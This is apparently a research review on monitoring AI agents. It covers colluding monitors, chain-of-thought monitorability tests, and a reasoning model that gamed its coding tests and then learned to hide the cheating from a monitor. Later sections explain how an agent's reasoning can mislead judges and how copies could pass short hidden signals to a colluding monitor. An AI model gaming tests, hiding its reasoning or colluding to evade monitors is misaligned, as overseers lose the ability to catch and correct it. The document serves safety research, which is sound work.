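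A careful colluder would stay silent only some of the time. Suppose its miss rate is 10 percentage points higher than an honest monitor's. To detect the difference, the developer would usually need about 50 staged violations if honest monitors miss 5%, and about 150 if they miss 40%. Both numbers assume that the developer already knows honest monitors' miss rate exactly and that the monitor behaves the same way in tests as in real work.

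The miss rate expected of an honest monitor has to be measured on records similar in length and content to the ones it will review. If the rate came from short transcripts, an honest monitor would seem to miss far too much on long ones and would look like a colluder. But a developer used to misses on long records may stop investigating them, which would make it easier for a colluding monitor to go undetected.

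It is also hard to measure how often an untrusted monitor misses violations by mistake. Its miss rate includes any violations it deliberately fails to report, and a trusted monitor's miss rate is a poor substitute because trusted monitors are usually weaker. One partial solution is to have the untrusted monitor search long transcripts for details it has no reason to hide, such as a mismatched invoice number. If it finds these far more reliably than equally obscure violations, length alone doesn't explain the violations it misses.

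An overseer can also test the monitor on a shortened record. If the monitor missed the billing breach because the full record was too long, it should catch the breach when it receives only the developer's instructions, step 58 and step 152. If it still doesn't flag the breach, the cause is probably something else, such as leniency or collusion. The test can't distinguish between these two, and a capable colluder might flag the short version to make its earlier silence look like an honest mistake.

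Ledgers create a similar problem one stage earlier. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that a fact missing from a ledger is missing from every later check. They did not test agents that try to keep evidence out of the ledger. A colluding ledger writer could do even more damage, because an honest judge would never see what the writer omitted.

Omissions from a ledger are easier to check than suspicion scores, because a script can compare the ledger with the log of the agent's actions. In an audit of 611 actions, the best type of ledger recorded the action together with its recipient, amount or file 71% of the time. The other 29% of the time, a writer with no reason to hide anything left out such details or recorded them separately from the action, so a single omission would be weak evidence of collusion.

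### Splitting the work among copies

A developer could divide an overloaded monitor's work among several monitors. If only one available model is capable enough, they will all be copies of that model.

Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, found that giving every copy of a model the full evidence but only some of the questions can improve honest judgements. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 judged an attempt to replicate a research paper against 116 criteria. They measured its agreement with human experts using *kappa*, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A single call reached 0.60 and did no better with a larger budget. Separate calls with the same total budget reached 0.79.

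Smaller groups of questions can give worse results. In another comparison, groups of 32 criteria scored 0.86, while one criterion per call scored 0.73 and used about 23 times as many input tokens. Splitting also has little effect when the model can already handle the questions together. On 22 questions about clinical trials, it helped Claude Haiku 4.5 but not the two stronger Claude models. Splitting might help a monitor that checks a transcript against 50 company rules, but it can't help one that checks only whether the agent accessed the live database, because that is a single question.

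Copies of a model are less useful for catching one another's mistakes because they tend to make the same ones. Different models also share many errors, but they may be better at catching each other's errors caused by long inputs. According to *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), the examples affected by added context are largely specific to each model.

If copies share the agent's aim, dividing the questions among them doesn't solve the problem, because the copy with the relevant question can still see the breach and keep quiet. Dividing the record might make the breach harder to hide. A copy that lists the facts in steps 41 to 60 of the billing task would see the password but not the later login, so it would have less reason to leave the password out. Another copy could list the facts around step 152, and a trusted model could compare the two lists. But an honest copy would also have less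 reason to include the password, since it would be one line in an old settings file. None of these experiments tested monitors that were trying to collude, so it is unclear whether hiding the wider context would prevent more deliberate omissions than it would cause honest ones.

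## Experiments on whether reading the chain of thought helps

An agent's written reasoning makes its record longer, and monitors already perform poorly on long records. The reasoning is worth including only if it helps a monitor catch misbehaviour it would miss if it saw the actions alone. The agent's remark at step 134 of the billing task might help in this way.

### Necessity and habit

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model might write down what it is doing either because it needs to or because it tends to even when it doesn't need to.

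The need arises because most language models are *transformers*, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Results can move only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a late result in an early layer, the model has to write it out as text and read it back in. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. It could do 60 successive steps without writing anything, but a 1,000-step calculation would have to pass through written text at least 16 times. Models first learn to write from human text, so people can usually read what the models write along the way.

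Everything a model writes without needing to counts as habit. For example, the agent in the billing task may have needed to write down which invoices were missing, but it didn't need to add that reading a few of them hardly counts as using the live database.

A monitor can catch misbehaviour whether a model writes out its reasoning from necessity or from habit. A chain of thought with no trace of a harmful plan is some evidence that there was no plan if the plan would have taken a lot of reasoning. It is weak evidence if the harmful act takes almost no reasoning, as with reading a forbidden database. A model's habits can also change with training, or because it learns that someone is reading. Even when a model needs to write out some of its reasoning, it could write the harmless part and keep the incriminating part short enough that it doesn't need to be written. Korbak and colleagues say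 it is unclear how much of the success of chain-of-thought monitoring so far comes from necessity and how much from habit.

### Catching a model that cheated on its tests

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They had trained a reasoning model, from the same family as o3-mini but more capable, to write code that passed automated tests. During training, the model found that it could pass without doing the work by ending the program before all the tests had run or by causing the tests to be skipped. Both methods spread to nearly every training task.

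The researchers could find these two cheats afterwards with a simple text search, so they knew how many a monitor should have caught. The monitor was GPT-4o, which is older than the agent and much weaker at programming.

| What GPT-4o read | Ending early | Skipping tests | Both cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The catch rate rose with little loss of precision. With the reasoning, 77% of flags matched one of the two cheats, compared with 81% without it, and some of the remaining flags were for other kinds of cheating.

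The result is encouraging for developers who would rather not depend on an untrusted monitor, because a trusted monitor may be good enough if an agent's reasoning lets a weak model spot what it would otherwise miss. But these cheats were easy to describe, and the researchers noticed the first of them at about the same time as the monitor flagged it. GPT-4o-mini, an even weaker model, caught far fewer of them.

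Baker and colleagues then asked whether a developer could use the monitor to train the cheating away. They used a less advanced model and deliberately left it able to edit the tests in its tasks, although they had instructed it not to. The monitor, GPT-4o, read only the model's reasoning. Under ordinary training, the model cheated more and more, but it wrote about the cheating so openly that GPT-4o caught nearly all of it.

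In a second version, the model earned its reward only if the tests passed and GPT-4o found nothing wrong with its reasoning. This model cheated less, though still at a significant rate, and the monitor's catch rate fell almost to zero because the model had learned to cheat while writing innocent-looking reasoning. Early in training, the added condition had helped, producing more honest solutions without more cheating. The researchers could see the later shift to hidden cheating only because they had a separate way to detect cheating, which a developer usually won't have.

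The model could edit a test without much thought, so the experiment shows that training can remove a habit of writing out its reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model needs to do so for harder cheats. Baker and colleagues expect complex cheats to be harder to carry out without written reasoning, at least for now. OpenAI says it aims to avoid putting strong pressure directly on its models' chains of thought.

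### OpenAI's suite of tests

By the end of 2025, researchers were measuring monitorability in several ways, and their results were hard to compare. In December, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a common suite of 13 evaluations across 24 environments. They group the evaluations into three designs. The examples here come from *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which ran six of the evaluations on 12 models.

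- **Intervention.** Researchers change something in the model's input and see whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behaviour. For example, they ask a difficult science question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer.
- **Process.** The task has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. For a physics question, the researchers have a list of the theorems that each solution requires.
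- **Outcome property.** The monitor predicts something about the model's output that the researchers can check. For example, they ask about a chart but leave out the image, and the monitor predicts whether the model will admit that the image is missing or answer as if it had seen it.

Of these examples, only the missing chart tests whether the monitor can detect dishonesty. The hint question measures whether a model mentions an influence on its answer, and the physics question measures whether it writes out its method. A model could do well on both and still not disclose that it broke a rule. Models also seem to write things down for different reasons in these two cases. A hard physics problem may require written working, while copying a hinted answer requires almost none, so a model that mentions the hint probably does so out of habit.

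### Working out a score

The suite's basic score multiplies the monitor's catch rate by the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. This score needs adjusting for hint questions, because a model may give the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint. In that case, a monitor that reports no influence is correct.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, set out the calculation, and *OwlSight* (2026), which presents a monitor for chains of thought, gives the same formula:

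score = min(1, *c* / *e*) × √(*n*₁*n*₀), where *e* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Suppose researchers collect 100 responses to a question with the hint and 100 without it. The model gives the hinted answer 80 times with the hint and 20 times without, so *p*₁ is 0.8 and *p*₀ is 0.2. The hint seems to account for about 60 of the 80 hinted answers, so *e* is 60/80, or 0.75.

The monitor reports an influence in 48 of those 80 responses, so its unadjusted catch rate *c* is 0.6. Dividing by *e* gives 0.8. The monitor correctly reports no influence in 18 of the 20 responses in which the model was given the hint but answered differently, so *n*₁ is 0.9. It also correctly reports no influence in 98 of the 100 responses without a hint, so *n*₀ is 0.98. The square root of *n*₁ × *n*₀ is about 0.94, and the score is 0.8 × 0.94, or about 0.75. Without dividing by *e*, the score would be 0.56.

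The adjustment favors the monitor by counting all 48 reports as if they fell on the 60 responses that the hint changed. If 20 of them fell on responses that would have been the same without the hint, the monitor caught only 28 of the 60, or 47%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that the adjusted catch rate is an upper limit on the true one, and that even unlimited data may not narrow the range of possible true rates. The uncertainty disappears if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* also drops *n*₀ from its version of the score, so scores from different papers aren't always comparable.

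The calculation skips any question on which the hint had no effect. But with only a few responses per question, some hints will look effective by chance. Guan and colleagues therefore choose the questions with one batch of responses and score the monitor on another, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

A good score on hint questions may still overstate how well a monitor would do in real use. In the version Xiong and colleagues use, the monitor receives the hint along with the model's reasoning and only has to judge whether the hint had an effect. A monitor reviewing the billing task would have to work out for itself that a password from step 58 matters.

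Some of the tests also reveal little about which model is easier to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used the suite to compare two models, but left out five intervention datasets because at least one of the models barely responded to the change in its input. It also had no results for the only outcome test that OpenAI had released publicly, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, scores on the physics questions were close to the maximum for many of the 12 models. Scores on Scruples, which tests whether a user's opinion sways a model's moral judgement, were close to the minimum. OpenAI expected part of this problem, since tests that rely on misbehaviour become less informative as models behave better under testing.

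### Longer reasoning, more training and larger models

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, a monitor did much better with the chain of thought than with actions and outputs alone. More time to reason also helped the monitor more when it could read the agent's chain of thought, at least when the agent was OpenAI's o4-mini.

**Length.** Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, but shortening a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily make it hard to monitor. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to reason more briefly and tested whether a monitor could tell when a user's preferences, or a misleading remark added to a medical question, had changed a model's answer. The monitor mostly still could, perhaps because a model can admit such an influence in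 one sentence. Monitorability fell when reasoning was shortened very heavily, and how far it fell depended on how much shorter a model's reasoning had become, regardless of its final length.

DiffusionGemma gives similar evidence. It drafts a whole passage and revises it repeatedly, unlike most language models, which write one token at a time. It was about as easy to monitor as a comparable Gemma model, although its chains of thought were shorter.

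When an agent works on a long task, extra reasoning also lengthens the trajectory, which makes it harder to monitor. Single-question tests can't show whether the added difficulty outweighs the benefit of the extra reasoning over hundreds of steps.

**Training.** OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its largest runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its successful attempts become more likely. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Xiong and colleagues found a similar early rise in two small models, but its size depended on the training data. With all the training data combined, the monitorability score rose by 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by another 0.09 later, whereas with mathematics alone it rose by 0.11 and then fell by 0.04. Exercises in following detailed instructions helped most consistently, while training one of the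 models on science questions made it harder to monitor on code. Monitorability didn't reliably improve with ability, so developers have to measure it after training.

**Size.** A larger model does more computation for each token, so it may be able to leave more of its reasoning unwritten. OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training compute varied by a factor of about 100, then compared them at the same level of ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Choosing the smaller model requires more computing power and slightly reduces ability, which OpenAI calls a *monitorability tax*. The evidence is thin, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the pattern.

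**Follow-up questions.** After a model had answered, the researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, and also gave the monitor the model's reasoning about that question. This helped the monitor, especially when the original reasoning was brief, and repeating the question helped further. Follow-up questions helped less if the monitor saw only the model's reply. OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming in their replies but reveal more in their chains of thought.

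OpenAI has a separate monitor read the follow-up and make the judgement, rather than relying on the agent's opinion of its own work. The method therefore doesn't conflict with the advice of Khullar and colleagues, who found that models are too lenient when asked to rate their own earlier actions. OpenAI describes the results as preliminary. In practice, a developer can save the method for runs that already look suspicious, which is an advantage.

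### METR's test with a second task

Most of the suite's examples are very different from the work of an agent with tools. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published early results from a more agent-like test in January 2026. Each agent had a main task and a second task to complete without the monitor detecting it. The monitor was told only about the main task.

The six main tasks would take a person from about two minutes to several hours. In one, the agent looked up how many people had voted in an Austrian election, and in another it completed an exercise from a machine learning course. The second tasks, nine in all, would take a person from about ten seconds to two hours. They included copying a line of text into a file and installing software with a known security flaw.

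The monitor gave the probability that the agent had been doing something other than its main task. For each pairing of agent and monitor, METR set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of runs that contained only the main task. The table shows the average catch rates for runs in which the agent completed its second task.

| Agent | Without its reasoning | With its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
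| GPT-5 | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

The gain for GPT-5 is 28 percentage points, but METR's summary of its findings still gives a gain of more than 50 points, which matches results METR has since withdrawn. METR first reported catch rates of 39% and 92%, changed them to 30% and 88% later in January, and corrected them to 52% and 80% in July.

The smaller gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 has at least two possible explanations. METR had GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's, which may have left out the revealing passages. The monitors also often caught Claude without seeing any of its reasoning, so there was less room for improvement. METR warns against comparing the two agents' averages directly because they come from different sets of runs.

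The exact percentages deserve some caution. METR used about 120 harmless runs to set a threshold, so a 5% false positive rate depended on roughly six of them. The averages also exclude runs too long for a monitor to process. Reasoning lengthens a transcript, so the runs that remained when monitors could read the reasoning may have been easier cases.

Monitors caught more when they were more capable and less when the agents were more capable. METR found no convincing trend with the length of either task, but it had too few tasks to rule one out. At OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI models to read the runs that included GPT-5's reasoning. Those monitors were related to the agent, as untrusted monitors often are, so the comparison can't show whether another company's models would have caught more.

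### Checking the argument or checking the answer

A monitor can find a confession in a chain of thought, or notice that the conclusion is wrong, without following the reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested how well monitors follow the reasoning itself. They collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three leading models, with the steps numbered, and established where each solution first went wrong. Physicists labelled most of the solutions, two AI models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements.

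Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error along the way. The last group resembles cases where an agent breaks a rule to write code that passes every test, because in both the result looks fine and the problem is visible only in the steps.

Yeadon and colleagues had eight monitors look for errors in physics solutions. They averaged each monitor's catch rate with the share of sound solutions it left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Without the correct answer, the monitors averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.53 to 0.84. With it, they averaged 0.80. The improvement came from solutions with a wrong answer, where the catch rate rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a hidden error, the catch rate fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be chance. A rule that compared each final answer with the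 correct one, without reading any reasoning, would have scored 0.89.

Next the researchers showed monitors solutions with a wrong answer and told them that the answer was correct. Monitors flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor given no answer had correctly identified the step with the first error. When told that the wrong answer was correct, the same monitor judged the solution sound in 98 of those cases.

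When the researchers instead paired sound solutions with a false key that contradicted them, flags rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new flags, the monitors wrongly blamed a particular step in the middle of the reasoning. Requiring monitors to cite the steps behind their scores, as suggested earlier, is therefore useful only if somebody checks the citations.

Better monitors were no less likely to be misled by a false answer key. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, was the best of the eight monitors when given no answer. It flagged 83% of the faulty solutions in that condition, but 19% when told that their conclusions were right.

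An agent's trajectory can contain something much like an answer key. In the billing task, all the tests pass, and a monitor that treats this as proof of good work may be less critical of the steps that led there. This concern extrapolates from physics problems, and trusting a reliable answer is often reasonable. The evidence on right answers with hidden errors is also thin, since only two of the 24 errors undermined the main argument. The rest were slips that the model repaired, errors in side remarks, or mistakes that did not affect the result.

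The monitors also did slightly worse when they had to judge each step before seeing the next, as a blocking monitor does. Their average fell from 0.64 to 0.61, and they found the exact step in 20% of faulty solutions, down from 26%.

### Monitors that are trying

In all these experiments, the researchers asked a model to look for something and assumed its verdict was its best effort. This is a sensible way to measure how much information a chain of thought contains, but if a monitor had held back, its score would have been lower and the agent's reasoning would have looked less informative than it was.

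Baker and colleagues briefly discuss this problem for models whose reasoning drifts away from ordinary language. Another copy of the agent might still be able to read that reasoning and could serve as the monitor, but developers would then have to rule out collusion between the two copies.

METR's results for GPT-5 illustrate how collusion could cancel the benefit of reading the reasoning. Suppose an honest monitor catches 80% of bad runs when it can read the reasoning and 52% when it can't. If there is a 35% chance that the monitor always stays silent to protect the agent, its expected catch rate with the reasoning is 65% of 80%, or 52%. An honest monitor of the same ability would catch just as many bad runs without seeing the reasoning.

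## Experiments on when the chain of thought misleads a monitor or aids a colluder

An agent's reasoning is useful evidence, but an untrusted agent could write it to influence the monitor. The reasoning could persuade an honest monitor that a violation was acceptable, reveal to a monitor inclined to collude that the agent is a copy of it, or carry a message that human readers would miss. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists both after-the-fact rationalisation and collusion between monitor and model among the ways that monitoring can fail. Experiments have shown that reasoning can mislead honest monitors, but there is much less evidence that it helps a monitor recognise a copy or carries hidden messages.

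### Reasoning that misleads an honest monitor

The clearest evidence comes from *Gaming the Judge* (2026), which rewrote the reasoning in 800 records of agents using websites but left the actions and screenshots unchanged. Any change in a judge's verdict therefore had to come from the new text. Nine models judged whether each agent had completed its task, and they passed many more of the failed runs after the rewriting. The most effective kind of rewriting raised the share of failed runs that GPT-4o passed by 27 percentage points. False claims about what had happened misled the judges more than a confident tone did.

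Warning the judges not to trust the reasoning cut GPT-4o's increase to 18 points, and cut the increase for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 from 7.5 points to 3. The more sceptical judges also often rejected more of the runs that had really succeeded. Similarly, a monitor that distrusts all reasoning would probably raise more false flags.

These judges were looking for success, not misbehaviour, and most of them are now old. A careful judge could also have checked the false claims against the screenshots. At step 134 of the billing task, the agent's excuse was that reading a few invoices hardly counts as using the live database. This is harder to check because it is a lenient reading of the rule rather than a false claim about events, and the monitor has to decide whether to accept it.

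Agents sometimes write in this way without being asked to mislead anyone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one coding test, Astra often described a way around a restriction as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly called it a workaround. When both models' reasoning was short, the monitor did worse with Astra's. OpenAI attributes most of this gap to where the monitor drew the line between acceptable and unacceptable code, and only part to Astra's milder wording. It doesn't consider the wording proof that Astra was hiding anything.

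Persuasion makes an agent's reasoning less useful to a monitor, but reading it may still help. Baker and colleagues' monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning, although that agent had no particular reason to tailor its reasoning to a monitor.

### Recognising a copy's reasoning

To favour its own copies, a monitor has to recognise their output. Earlier research found that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and a chain of thought may be more distinctive than the finished code. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Astra before its release and found that it reasons in a more compressed style than earlier OpenAI models, with more unclear phrases. According to OpenAI, the institute also has preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes harder to read in the later turns of a long task.

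A style like this could let a copy of the agent recognize the agent, and could also make a copy the most useful monitor. UK AISI expects some of the obscure phrases to make sense to a reader with the right context, which another instance of the same model might be more likely to have. Developers would then have a stronger reason to use a copy as the monitor, even though it is the monitor they can least vouch for.

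Self-recognition matters only if it changes the monitor's verdict. In Khullar and colleagues' experiments, telling monitors that they had written a patch barely changed their verdicts. But these monitors were reading patches rather than chains of thought, and had no evident goal of protecting the author. The result therefore doesn't rule out favouritism by a monitor that has such a goal.

A developer could look for this effect by having an unrelated model paraphrase an agent's reasoning while keeping every fact. The suspect monitor would then score the original and the paraphrase in separate calls. If it consistently scored the original more leniently, the wording would be affecting its scores. That wouldn't prove collusion, because an honest monitor may also score a familiar style more leniently.

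### How well models control what they write

A model needs a good deal of control over its reasoning to put a message in it. In March 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues introduced CoT-Control, a test of this ability, and found that the models of the time had little of it. This was reassuring because a model that can't follow an open instruction about its reasoning would presumably also struggle to disguise that reasoning.

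CoT-Control has more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain words related to the problem, or adding a given word to every sentence. The test checks whether the model's reasoning followed the instruction. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to break the instruction, so a model that writes less looks more controllable. OpenAI therefore compares models on chains of thought of similar length.

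| Model | Instructions followed when the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra's advantage appeared with all eight types of instruction and on all three sets of questions that OpenAI reports. In UK AISI's own evaluation, Astra complied on 93% of samples and Sol on 48%. UK AISI also found that control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

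One example in the card is a physics question with an instruction to alternate between upper- and lowercase letters. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on whether and how to comply, but did not comply. Astra alternated the letters from the first word and reached the right answer. Another example asked for the name of an official, with an instruction to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. Recalling a name may require no written reasoning, so this may not be a case of hidden reasoning.

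These results measure the model's ability rather than its inclination, because the model was following a request in its prompt and the test gave it no reason to deceive anyone. The results still remove much of the earlier reassurance, at least for short chains of thought.

### Hidden calculations and short signals

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two main ways a model could fail to produce reasoning that a monitor can use. It could write no reasoning, or it could encode its reasoning in text that appears to be about something else. Encoded reasoning would especially help a colluder, because an agent could plan a complicated violation in full view of human reviewers.

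OpenAI tested whether Astra could do a long calculation inside unrelated text by giving it a programming task together with a mathematics problem to solve without a monitor noticing. The problems took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them during the programming task, but a monitor that read the full record always detected the extra work. The monitor was told to look for irrelevant mathematics, which is easier than looking for unspecified misconduct. Still, the test produced no sign that Astra had this ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) infers that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks".

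The result limits what an agent could secretly work out in its chain of thought. If a violation takes thousands of tokens of planning, the text has to carry every intermediate result from one step to the next, and Astra apparently can't disguise that much content. A signal to a colluding monitor could be far smaller, because "stay silent about this one" takes only a single yes or no, and the monitor doesn't have to calculate anything with it. A search for hidden calculations could easily miss such a signal.

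Even a short signal has to be distinctive. If it were a choice between two equally common phrases, about half of all harmless runs would contain it by accident. A pattern of ten independent choices of this kind would occur by accident in only about one run in 1,024. CoT-Control suggests that Astra could often produce a pattern on request, but the agent and the monitor would also have to agree on what it meant. Two copies might settle on the same pattern without communicating, as most of Schelling's subjects settled on heads, or they might learn one if developers trained them together, but CoT-Control doesn't test either possibility.

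A colluding monitor often wouldn't need a signal. If it favours every copy of itself and can see the login at step 152 of the billing task, it can give the run a low score. A signal would be more useful to a monitor that protects only some agents, such as those that broke a rule on purpose to pursue an aim it shares, and can't identify them from their actions.

### What Astra leaves out

Astra's reasoning became less useful to monitors mainly because there was less of it. OpenAI ran the suite developed by Guan and colleagues, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, and compared the three views of each run:

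- From the reasoning alone, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol at most lengths, though the gap narrowed when the reasoning was longer.
- From the full record, Astra was also harder to monitor at most lengths.
- From the actions alone, it was easier to monitor.

At the same effort setting, Astra usually wrote much shorter chains of thought than Sol and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. On several tests, the two models were about equally easy to monitor when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. OpenAI concludes that Astra has less need to write out its reasoning and less tendency to do so.

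On two tests the gap remained even when Astra wrote at length. In one, a patient's opinion about a medical question affected Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that seemed independent of that opinion. Researchers could see the influence only by comparing many answers given with and without the opinion. A monitor reading one record can't make that comparison and may find nothing wrong with the rationale.

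The better results from actions alone are partly real. On two tests, Astra's final answers were more likely than Sol's to mention the information that had influenced them. On another, Astra scored better because it was worse at concealing a violation. OpenAI attributes the remaining large differences mostly to quirks of the tests, including one score that depended on two missed cases.

Other models can be more open in their reasoning than in their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested models with publicly released weights on questions that included misleading hints. When the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the answer omitted it 55.4% of the time. In 11.8% of all cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

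Astra can also solve harder mathematics problems than Sol without writing any reasoning. In UK AISI's tests under this condition, Astra had a 50% success rate on competition problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. OpenAI has no plans to offer customers a setting without reasoning, but an agent that can solve harder problems without writing can also leave more of its reasoning out of its chain of thought when it does write one.

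A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can miss what influenced its answer, even when the task is too hard to do without that reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* tested this on difficult medical diagnoses, using cases in which a model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without writing out its reasoning. The researchers then varied details of the patient to see which ones affected the answer. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and one clinical detail influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never mentioned either.

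The paper's explanation is that a model may need written reasoning for one part of a task but take another factor into account without writing about it. For example, it might convert laboratory results into other units on paper but adjust for a patient's age in a single pass. The agent in the billing task could likewise write pages about database formats and say nothing about its choice to use the live database. The researchers expect an influence to become visible when processing it takes many consecutive steps, but they haven't shown this. They tested only four models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, and the influences they studied were harmless.

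When OpenAI instead pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only its reasoning. Specialised monitors with the full record caught nearly all of its sabotage, but OpenAI says it probably couldn't reliably catch deliberate underperformance on tests. OpenAI released the model anyway, citing other evaluations in which Astra respected security restrictions more often than Sol.

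### The dispute over Astra's architecture

Shortly before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) drew attention to a possible cause, Astra's reported use of *recurrent depth*. In this design, also called a looped transformer, text passes through some layers several times before the model writes the next token. The model can therefore do more computation that doesn't appear in its chain of thought.

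Kahn (2026) interviewed researchers and collected their public reactions in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Others worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the technique and taking it much further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that monitoring could become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He and his colleagues said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Tech Brew quotes him as saying that the company's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing", partly because models are better at manipulating how they word their thoughts.

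In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the rise in controllability. It is also fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training. Unlike in earlier models, controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, and it was correlated with the ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

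This doesn't fully answer the critics. Most of the decline in monitorability came from shorter chains of thought, and a model that does more computation per token could need fewer tokens even without better control over them. But Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that making an ordinary model larger would have the same effect.

Experiments on small models give some support to both sides. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* tested Ouro models, which can run with different numbers of loops. When the smaller model was told to conceal its use of a hint, increasing the loops from the default four to eight lowered its monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. On five of the eight tasks, extra loops made little difference. The paper also compared looped models with ordinary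 ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor. The largest Ouro model tested has only 2.6 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to Astra.

Monitoring also seems to be getting harder at other companies. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning remained legible, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. This fits OpenAI's view that the causes go beyond one design, but it is weak evidence because outsiders don't know how similar these companies' architectures are.

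Outside researchers would need more information to settle the question. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how many successive steps of thinking a model's architecture lets it do without writing anything down. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders the raw chains of thought and the relevant details of the architecture, so the outsiders can check whether a model still needs to write out complex reasoning.

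### What to show a monitor that may be colluding

An honest monitor generally does best with the full record, which OpenAI uses to monitor Astra. But the full record also exposes the monitor to any excuses, recognisable style or signals in the agent's reasoning.

Showing the monitor only the agent's actions prevents the agent from using its reasoning to mislead the monitor or collude with it, but the agent can still write persuasive comments in its code, and its programming style may identify it. How much this weakens monitoring depends on the kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be incriminating enough without the reasoning. Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect from actions alone, because a strategic failure and an honest mistake can look the same.

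A simple calculation shows when hiding the reasoning would be worthwhile. Suppose an honest monitor catches a share *f* of bad runs with the full record and *a* with the actions alone. Let *s* be the chance that the monitor deliberately stays silent when it sees everything, and *t* the chance when it sees only actions. Hiding the reasoning catches more bad runs if

*a*(1 − *t*) > *f*(1 − *s*)

METR's average catch rates for GPT-5 were 80% with the reasoning and 52% without it. If the monitor stayed silent 10% of the time when it saw only actions, it would catch 46.8% of bad runs. Showing it the reasoning as well would lower that rate only if it then stayed silent more than 41.5% of the time. METR's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 78% and 72%, which would put that threshold at about 17%.

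The case for hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor depends on how much the reasoning encourages collusion. General suspicion of the monitor isn't enough, because a monitor that would stay silent equally often with or without the reasoning catches more when it sees everything. The case is stronger when the reasoning is less informative. Astra was easier than Sol to monitor from its actions and harder to monitor from the full record, so hiding Astra's reasoning would generally reduce detection less.

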